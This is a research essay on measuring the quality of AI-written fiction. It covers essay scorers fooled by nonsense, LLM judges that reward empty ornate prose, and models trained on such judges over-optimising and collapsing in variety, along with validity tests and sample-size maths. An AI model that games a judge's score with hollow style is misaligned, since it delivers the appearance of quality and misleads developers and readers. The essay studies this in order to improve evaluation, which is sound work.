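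Educational Testing Service (ETS), which makes e-rater, responded with a filter. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), who worked there, aimed to detect essays from Perelman's program without flagging honest ones. Perelman replied that the filter was unnecessary because no student could run his program in an exam. Students can memorise rare words and pad their sentences, however, and he thought the filter would almost certainly miss that. He also pointed out that the updated e-rater still gave the nonsense essays respectable marks, including 5s for about three quarters of one set of 20,000.

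Coached students are the closest human equivalent of a model trained on a score. On one type of essay, the automated scorer e-rater gave test-takers from mainland China an average of over half a point more than human markers did. Researchers at ETS suggested that coaching schools might be one reason, because they have students memorise long, well-formed passages that a person may recognise as off topic.

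Defenders of automated marking have called Perelman's essays "bad faith writing", according to NEPC, an education policy centre in Colorado. On this view, a tool meant for honest attempts shouldn't have to withstand deliberate nonsense. NEPC answers that it is bad faith to make students write for software that can't understand them. The defence fails for training because reinforcement learning can produce the equivalent of bad faith writing without anyone intending it.

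Modern LLM judges are much better than e-rater, and they don't just count rare words. DeepSeek R1, the judge Moëll tested, sorted his 30 texts into six levels of quality with 80% accuracy, and simpler vocabulary had only a small effect on its scores. These results are compatible with Heilig's, even apart from the difference in models, because Moëll used real writing and damaged versions of it, while Heilig made texts that pushed a few features to an extreme. A judge can do well on texts like Moëll's and badly on texts like Heilig's, just as the magazine's judge went from useful to harmful when the number of drafts rose from ten to a thousand.

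### Cheap tricks and taste

In the essay *Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, the pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist described DeepSeek R1's attempts at good fiction as full of "eyeball kicks", a term he took from the poet Allen Ginsberg for flashy phrases that impress a reader at once. In one story, a jar containing a boy's laughter shatters and the sound pools on the floorboards "like liquid amber". An experimental fiction model from OpenAI wrote of introducing absence and latency "like characters who drink tea in empty kitchens".

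Nostalgebraist and another blogger, Coagulopath, found the same few habits in several models, including pairing something abstract with something concrete, as in the jar of laughter. The models also kept reusing a small stock of images, such as shadows, echoes, whispers and heartbeats, and Heilig's whispering photons resemble these.

In May 2026 Scott Alexander built a theory of taste on this analysis on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He argues that bad taste means overusing the easiest of the tricks that people naturally like, the ones even a weak artist can do. These tricks work on newcomers but irritate people who have met them too often. Good taste, in his view, means avoiding them so that readers can notice subtler patterns, which only a master can get right. His literary example is "Her lips were the whispering echo of a granite conundrum", which sounds literary until the reader notices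 that it means nothing. A model could produce thousands of such phrases from a list of 20 or 30 evocative words and a template that joins an abstract noun to a concrete one.

Alexander compares AI prose to the essays that Kenyan pupils write for a school-leaving exam. One Kenyan writer, whose prose people had mistaken for ChatGPT's, recalled teachers telling the class to open with a proverb and to replace "walked" with "strode purposefully". Alexander thinks both styles developed because a writer with limited means was under heavy pressure to impress a reader who was easy to impress.

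The theory explains why experts and lay readers disagree about AI fiction, and it doesn't require either group to be wrong. It also implies that nobody can recognise bad taste from a single story. The jar of laughter is a decent image the first time, and even Alexander says that R1's phrases become grating mainly through repetition. A judge who scores one story at a time will therefore reward such an image no matter how many other stories contain it.

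Alexander himself raises several objections. If artists must give up every easy trick, and then every moderately easy one, eventually only ten geniuses can make art, only ten connoisseurs can enjoy it, and most people find everything ugly. A superintelligence might see all human art as easy tricks, but we would have little reason to stop enjoying it, so he asks why a human expert's boredom should count for more. He also doubts that refined taste brings more pleasure, since his small daughter enjoys a song about a train more than he remembers enjoying anything.

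His account of why R1 wrote this way is weaker than his account of taste. He suggests it was a small model with little room for complex ideas, but R1 has 671 billion parameters and was one of the largest openly available models of its time. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiments also make lack of ability an unlikely explanation, since further training on authors' books removed many of these habits.

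### Where the style came from

Heilig's tests show that some LLM judges reward pseudo-literary prose, and Ye and Benton's experiment shows that training on a weak judge can lower a stronger judge's scores. Neither shows that training on judges causes the whispers and echoes common in AI fiction. Heilig suspects that something like this is happening, because companies increasingly use models to judge one another's work and he found the same preference in successive model versions. But those versions could also share the preference because they learned from similar texts.

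Alexander says that R1 and OpenAI's fiction model "likely" learned from the ratings of people with little training. But according to DeepSeek's published account of R1, the preferences used to train its reward model for general helpfulness came from an earlier DeepSeek model. That fits Heilig's theory better than Alexander's, although it doesn't show that the reward model gave eyeball kicks higher scores.

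Models can also pick up a style without any judge. Gwern notes in *Generative AI mode collapse* that people use ChatGPT so widely to write and rewrite text, including training data for competing models, that even models never trained on human preferences end up imitating it.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* compared pairs of stories by GPT-5, a reasoning model, and GPT-4o. LLM judges scored GPT-5's story higher in 59 of 60 pairs, while the seven students were nearly evenly split. The judges do not seem to have simply preferred familiar wording, since GPT-5's story was less predictable to one of them, Llama 3.1 70B, in all 60 pairs. Average perplexity was 16.3 for GPT-5's stories and 9.5 for GPT-4o's.

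This could be because LLM judges favor striking language, or because training had adapted the reasoning models to LLM judges. The reasoning models' stories may also have been better in ways the students missed. GPT-5's sentences were 6.5 words shorter on average than GPT-4o's, so its prose was not more elaborate in every respect.

Models overuse some literary devices even when the aim is to write badly. *Dark & Stormy* (2025) compares human entries to the Bulwer-Lytton Fiction Contest, which rewards the worst opening sentence of an imaginary novel, with sentences models wrote for the same purpose. The models, including GPT-4.1, used more simile, metaphor and onomatopoeia than people did. They may just have taken their instructions too far, since similes were common in the human entries too, particularly in the purple prose category.

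An experiment could test whether training on a judge produces this style. Researchers could train three copies of one model, one with a judge that scores ornate prose higher, one with a judge that doesn't, and one with no judge. Readers who didn't know which copy wrote each story could then mark the empty images. If only the first copy's stories contained many, training on a judge can produce the style. Whether it did so in R1 or GPT-5 would still depend on which judges their developers used.

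### Why the stories become alike

Training can also reduce variety, even if the judge is excellent. Suppose a model writes two kinds of story equally often, and the judge correctly gives one kind an 8 and the other a 7. If each training step raises the odds of the first kind by 10%, the odds reach 117 to 1 after 50 steps, and more than 99% of the stories are of that kind. The 7s nearly disappear, even though they are good stories, because training compares them with the 8s and the scores don't reward a story for being different.

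Gwern criticizes benchmarks for overlooking this loss of variety, known as mode collapse. It also appeared when Ye and Benton trained the model on Claude's own scores, and they had to choose by hand when to stop training. The ceiling of 39 points therefore depends partly on how much sameness they were willing to accept.

Gwern describes odd symptoms, such as models that refuse to write unrhymed poetry or keep steering it towards rhyme. He thinks the problem persists because the same training makes a typical answer much better. A user who asks for one story sees only the improvement, because the problem becomes visible only across a large collection of stories.

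Users can't easily restore the lost variety. The usual way to get more varied text is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. If a single word decided which kind of story the model wrote, doubling the temperature would cut the odds in favor of the most common kind from 117:1 to about 11:1, and 92% of the stories would still be of that kind. Every other word would also become more random, which can make a story incoherent.

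### Remedies

Ye and Benton's results favour regularly asking the expert for written critiques of the model's latest stories. This would still be expensive with human experts. The cheapest version that recovered about 80% of the gain used 3,000 critiques at the start and 1,500 more in each round. If a writer takes 20 minutes to critique a story and earns $40 an hour, the first batch would cost $40,000 and each later one $20,000. Having writers score all 100,000 stories in the full training run would cost over a million dollars. Human critics would also disagree with one another far more than one model does with itself, so they might have to write more critiques for the same result.

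Using several judges helps if they have different weaknesses. Suppose the magazine adds a second judge that ignores ornament but makes random errors of the same size, and averages the two scores. The highest-scoring of a hundred drafts now has a true value of 1.09 instead of −0.09, and over-optimisation occurs only beyond a score that about one draft in two million reaches. If the second judge rewards ornament as much as the first, averaging changes nothing. LLM judges from different companies tend to give high scores to similar prose, so three of them may be little better than one. Ye and Benton's rubric method averaged three sets of scores from the same weak model, and over-optimisation still occurred. A reward model trained on editors' corrections would probably help more than another chatbot, because its errors are more likely to be different.

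Early stopping takes little extra effort, but it requires a measure of quality other than the training score, which keeps rising. Ye and Benton checked 100 stories with the expert every 50 steps while training with rubrics. They stopped early because they had found over-optimisation difficult to reverse. A developer can't reuse the stopping point from an earlier run, because it varied so much between runs of the same method.

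Human readers can supply that measure if developers don't train the model on the readers' verdicts. A hundred comparisons between the old and new versions' stories would take about 13 hours of reading, at 1,000 words a story. The margin of error would be about ten percentage points, small enough to detect a collapse in quality but not a slow decline. Four hundred comparisons would halve that margin. The verdicts also become less reliable as developers use them to choose between versions. If a developer trains a hundred versions and releases the one the panel liked best, part of that version's lead will come from whatever the panel overrates. Readers who had no part in the choice should therefore judge the final version.

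None of these remedies restores variety, because each still scores one story at a time. A developer could instead reward a whole batch of stories, for example with NoveltyBench's formula, under which a repeated answer earns nothing. In the earlier example, a second story of the kind that scores 8 would earn less than the first story of the kind that scores 7. But this reward also relies on a proxy, the program that decides whether two stories are really different. If the program counts a new setting as a new story, a model can learn to rewrite "The Ladder" with only the setting changed, such as from a farm to a ship.

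## Testing whether the evaluation measures quality

Psychologists faced this problem with anxiety and intelligence, which nobody can observe directly either. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to test a measure when there is no trusted standard to compare it with. The tester writes down what the construct should and shouldn't be related to, then checks whether the scores fit these predictions.

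Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test meant to measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores predict how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. But ambitious students might sweat too, so the test could be measuring ambition. If high scorers also seem tense to their friends, and scores are unrelated to career aims, ambition becomes a poor explanation. Each result rules out some rival explanations, but none proves that the test measures proneness to anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'".

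A measure can eventually become more trusted than the judgements that first supported it. People first trusted thermometers because their readings roughly agreed with touch. Thermometers then gave steadier results and fitted physical theory, so we now trust them over touch. A story evaluation would need similar support before we trusted it over careful readers, and none has it yet.

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, described two ways for a measure to fail. It can leave out part of what it is meant to measure, like a story rubric with no criterion for character, or it can include something irrelevant, like a judge that rewards length. He also counted the consequences of using scores as evidence about validity. A magazine might stop printing prose poems because they score badly, for example. This would count against the scores' validity if the judge was penalising missing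 paragraph breaks, but not if the prose poems were worse.

AI researchers often don't test whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence of validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The review doesn't cover benchmarks published only on websites, which include many writing leaderboards.

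Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers tend to go from a broad idea to a measuring procedure without explicitly defining what they want to measure. The magazine's broad idea might be literary quality, its definition "how strongly a story affects our subscribers", and its procedure a questionnaire. With these steps separated, a critic who thinks that *Salt Register*, the widow's prose poem, deserved more than 4.4 can say what went wrong. The definition may be at fault because subscribers are the wrong people to ask, or the procedure may have failed because they skimmed.

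### Known groups

A simple test is to score two groups of texts that should differ in quality, such as admired published stories and early drafts. If the drafts score as high as the published stories, the evaluation probably doesn't measure quality well.

Passing this test proves less than failing it, because the groups usually differ in more than quality. Published stories have been copy-edited, and a judge may recognise them. Cronbach and Meehl also warned against too clean a separation, since real groups overlap. If every published story outscores every draft, the judge may be responding to typos rather than quality. A better test compares unpublished drafts with final versions by the same writers, with the spelling corrected and the lengths matched. Even then, the later version isn't always better. The editor Gordon Lish cut Raymond Carver's stories heavily before publication, and some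 readers prefer the originals.

van Cranenburgh and Koolen (2020), in *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test*, in effect ran a known-groups test on people. They showed 48 readers a 250-word passage from each of eight Dutch novels, with the characters' names cut to initials, and asked how literary each passage was on a scale from 1 to 7. In an earlier survey, readers who knew the books had rated four of them highly literary and the other four middling. The passages from the first four averaged 4.75 and the rest 4.25.

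The groups differed in the expected direction, but only by half a point. A thriller that had ranked 156th of 401 novels in the survey came third of the eight, while a literary novel that had ranked seventh tied for fifth. The author's reputation may have helped the literary novel in the survey, or its passage may have been unrepresentative, but eight passages are too few to tell.

### Agreement and separation

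Two measures of the same quality should agree, and measures of different qualities should agree less. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls these convergent and discriminant validity and expresses them with a latent factor model. In its simplest form, this treats each score as a sum:

Score = (weight × shared quality) + the measure's own quirks + random error

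Agreement between two measures is stronger evidence that they track quality when they have different biases. Agreement between a chatbot and a panel of novelists is therefore better evidence than agreement between two chatbots, which are more likely to share biases.

A measure that agrees with human judgment on one task may not do so on another. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Tan, Choy and colleagues, 2026) measures how widely a model's ideas range by sampling ten possible next steps and grouping those with the same meaning. On 50 practical problems involving everyday objects, this measure agreed moderately with people (kappa = 0.56) about which model had the broader ideas. The paper also applies the measure to fiction, where a wide range of possible next sentences may matter less than a good choice among them.

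Low agreement between measures is hard to interpret. Across the 17 models in *CreativityPrism*, measures of novelty often had weak or negative correlations with other measures of creativity. Some of the measures may be bad, or novelty may be separate from the other aspects of creativity.

To test whether story scores reflect something other than quality, an evaluator can correlate them with length, use of rare words or the author's fame. Cronbach and Meehl showed how to interpret such a correlation. If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% (0.40²) of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity. This conclusion depends on the definition, so a correlation of 0.40 between story scores and length is a flaw only if the longer stories aren't better.

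### Do writing leaderboards measure general ability?

Schapiro and colleagues compared three writing leaderboards with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Arena's creative writing scores correlated with MMLU-Pro scores at 0.87, EQ-Bench's at 0.77 and Mazur's at 0.47. Mazur's figure predates the benchmark's switch to comparisons. Squaring Arena's correlation shows that its scores share 76% of their variation with MMLU-Pro.

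One explanation is that Arena's voters mostly reward general ability. A capable model follows the prompt, makes few mistakes and sounds confident, and a hurried visitor may vote for that regardless of the prose. Another is that more capable models write better stories. To write *Night Ferry*, the thriller about the chained lifeboats, a writer needs to know how a ship works and keep track of what each character knows. Developers may also improve writing and general knowledge at the same time, even if neither helps the other.

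A high correlation fits both readings, so comparing models with equal general ability is more informative. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored 0.87 on MMLU-Pro, but their Arena writing scores were 1,376 for GPT-5 and 1,462 for Claude. With that gap, Claude should win about 62% of votes between them, so Arena also measures something that MMLU-Pro does not.

It is less clear whether the part of Arena's scores that MMLU-Pro scores don't predict reflects creativity. Schapiro and colleagues also gave models the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten nouns as different from one another as possible. Scores on this task correlated at 0.39 with that part of Arena's scores. However, a simple program that picks words with distant meanings outscores both people and language models on the task. GPT-5.4, the highest-scoring model, used "quasar" in 39 of 40 answers at one setting.

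Mazur's lower correlation with MMLU-Pro is weak evidence that it isolates writing better, because the leaderboards covered different models. Arena's set included models with MMLU-Pro scores as low as 0.22, while the weakest in Mazur's scored about 0.62. A narrower range of ability usually lowers a correlation. For the 16 models with published scores on all three tests, Arena's correlation with MMLU-Pro is only about 0.6, against about 0.4 for Mazur's. With so few models, the remaining gap could easily be due to chance. Random error in Mazur's scores would also lower its correlation without making it a better measure of writing.

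An experiment could separate the two readings by changing how a model writes without changing what it knows. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's further training on an author's books might do this, since it led expert readers to prefer the model's writing. Researchers could enter a model in Arena before and after this training and check that its MMLU-Pro score stayed the same. If its writing score rose, voters would be responding to the prose. If experts saw a large improvement but the votes didn't change, the first reading would look more likely.

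### Controlled damage

An evaluator can also damage a story on purpose and see whether the score falls. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar case from medicine. Patients who had had brain surgery did worse on a maze test but not on ordinary verbal tests, and the maze test's inventor took this as evidence that his test was better at measuring planning.

Human readers are needed to confirm that a change made a passage worse, but Moëll's study of damaged passages had none. Suppose the magazine alters 50 stories in four ways, then asks readers and its LLM judge to compare each altered version with the original.

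| Change | Readers who prefer the original | LLM judge prefers the original |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs shuffled | 90% | 70% |
| A striking image added to every paragraph | 65% | 30% |
| Story padded to be a third longer | 80% | 50% |
| Characters renamed | 50% | 50% |

The judge is worse than readers at detecting a scrambled plot, doesn't penalize padding, and rates ornate versions higher, though most readers dislike them. Renaming the characters makes no difference, which suggests that altering a story doesn't by itself lower ratings from the judge or readers. With 50 stories, each of the judge's figures could be off by up to 14 percentage points, which is too little to explain the result for ornament.

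Some changes don't harm every story. *Salt Register* is a list, so shuffling might not hurt it, and extra images might suit a ghost story. Artificial damage is also cruder than most real weaknesses. A judge that detects shuffled paragraphs may miss a dull idea, and one that passes all four tests may still mistake the kind of nonsense Heilig wrote for good writing.

Coaching pupils for a test can help show what the test measures. If their schoolwork improves along with their scores, the test has some validity, but if only their scores improve, it measures test-taking. An evaluator can check a story score in the same way, by training a model to raise it and asking new readers whether the model's stories have improved.

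### Prizes, sales and reader ratings

A good evaluation might also predict what happens to a story later, such as whether people reread it, buy it or give it a prize. These outcomes are appealing because the evaluator doesn't control them, but all of them depend on things other than quality.

Rereading is probably the closest measure of quality, because it takes time and few people do it to impress anyone. It would favour *Salt Register*, which a few people read a dozen times, over a thriller whose ending readers already know. But parents also reread bedtime stories because their children insist, and students reread books for exams.

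Sales depend heavily on fame. *The Cuckoo's Calling* had sold about 1,500 hardback copies in Britain when newspapers revealed in 2013 that its author, Robert Galbraith, was J. K. Rowling. The book became a bestseller within days, although the text hadn't changed. Jonah Berger, Alan Sorensen and Scott Rasmussen (2010) found that negative reviews in *The New York Times* raised sales of unknown authors' books by 45%, though they reduced sales of established authors' books.

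Popularity can also make a work more popular. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) let about 14,000 people download songs by unknown bands. Some were split into eight separate groups and saw how often others in their group had downloaded each song. The best songs, judged by the choices of people who saw no counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but the success of the rest varied widely from group to group. If books work the same way, sales can help to distinguish very good books from very bad ones but are of little use for judging those in between.

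Prizes reflect the taste of a small jury and also change who reads the winning books. Balázs Kovács and Amanda Sharkey (2014) compared Goodreads ratings for prize-winning books with those for books that were only shortlisted. The winners' ratings fell after the announcement, probably because the prize attracted readers who wouldn't otherwise have chosen those books. An evaluation that correctly predicted the winners could therefore look wrong when checked against the ratings. *Good Books are Complex Matters* (2024), which used prizes, lists of canonical works and Goodreads ratings as stand-ins for quality, acknowledges that popularity, success and quality are hard to tell apart.

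Reader ratings depend heavily on the reader. In *Are some books better than others?*, Rosenbusch and Korthals (2025) analysed 566,121 Goodreads ratings of 49,674 books. Differences between books explained 3.5% of the variation in ratings, while differences between readers explained 30%, because some people rate nearly everything highly. The rest came from individual taste for particular books and from chance. They conclude that a stranger's opinion is worthless for finding an enjoyable book.

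That may be right for a single rating, but averages can still be useful. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of about 110 ratings from randomly chosen readers would have a reliability of 0.80. Among experienced reviewers, differences between books explained 7.7% of the variation, so about 48 ratings would be enough for the same reliability. The 3.5% figure may also understate how much books differ. The sample was mostly professionally published books, which readers had chosen for themselves, and Goodreads doesn't check that people have read what they rate. A sample that included rejected manuscripts would probably show larger differences.

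These outcomes are most useful when the evaluator can remove the influence of the author's fame. The magazine could print twelve stories without the authors' names and record which ones subscribers reread over the next year. If the scores predict rereading better than length or genre does, that is good evidence that the evaluation measures quality. A year is a long time for an AI developer, though, because the model that wrote the stories may be obsolete by then.

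### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose readers compare stories by two models and the new model's stories would win 55% of the time in the long run. A small study could easily miss this. Evaluators usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a test that would wrongly report a difference between equal models only 5% of the time. The number of independent comparisons needed is:

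n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / (0.55 − 0.5)² ≈ 780

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Smaller differences need far more data, and detecting a 52% win rate takes about 4,900 comparisons.

These figures assume that every comparison uses a new prompt, but evaluators often collect several judgements per prompt to save money. If ten readers compare the same two stories about a borrowed ladder, their votes aren't ten independent pieces of evidence about the models, because one model may just have had a good idea for that prompt. The required number grows by this factor:

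1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of judgements per prompt and ρ is the correlation between judgements on the same prompt. A modest correlation of 0.2 means that two readers of the same pair agree about 60% of the time when the models are evenly matched. With ten judgements per prompt, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the study needs about 2,200 judgements on 220 prompts. At half an hour per judgement and $40 an hour, that costs $44,000, compared with $15,600 for one judgement on each of 780 prompts. New prompts are therefore a better use of readers' time than more judgements on old ones, unless the stories are expensive to produce.

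The number of prompts also limits how small a difference a test can detect, however many judgements it collects. With 32 prompts, as in EQ-Bench, one pair of stories per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, even a million judgements would be no more informative than 160 independent ones (32 / 0.2). Such a test could reliably detect a win rate of about 61%, but not 55%. The limit doesn't apply if the evaluator cares only about those 32 pairs of stories, but most leaderboard readers want to know how a model will do on their own prompts.

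### What to disclose

Wallach and colleagues say that measurements should always be reported with their definition, procedure and validity checks. Bean and colleagues recommend reporting the sample size, the uncertainty, who the human raters were and the common kinds of failure. A short disclosure for the magazine's comparison of two models might look like this.

| Item | What the magazine reports |
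|---|---|
| Construct | How strongly a very short story affects our subscribers. We did not measure originality. |
| Judges | 110 subscribers, paid by the hour, each made 20 comparisons without knowing who wrote the stories. An LLM judge compared the same pairs, and its version and full instructions are attached. |
| Prompts | Two editors wrote 220 prompts. Each model answered each prompt once, and we discarded no stories. |
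| Agreement | Two readers of the same pair chose the same story 60% of the time. Chance would give about 50%. |
| Uncertainty | The new model won 55% of readers' comparisons, with a 95% interval of 52% to 58% after allowing for repeated prompts. |
| Known failures | In a separate test, the LLM judge preferred stories with an added image in every paragraph 70% of the time. Readers did so 35% of the time. |

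Each line lets someone else decide whether the result applies to them. A publisher of experimental fiction could see that the magazine didn't measure originality, and a developer could see that the LLM judge is unsafe to train on. The interval accounts for repeated prompts but not for repeated readers, so it is too narrow if a few subscribers with unusual taste caused much of the new model's lead. A statistician might ask for the individual votes to check this.

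Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some test items private because developers can train models on published prompts. The magazine could publish 20 of its prompts and let an outside researcher inspect the other 200.
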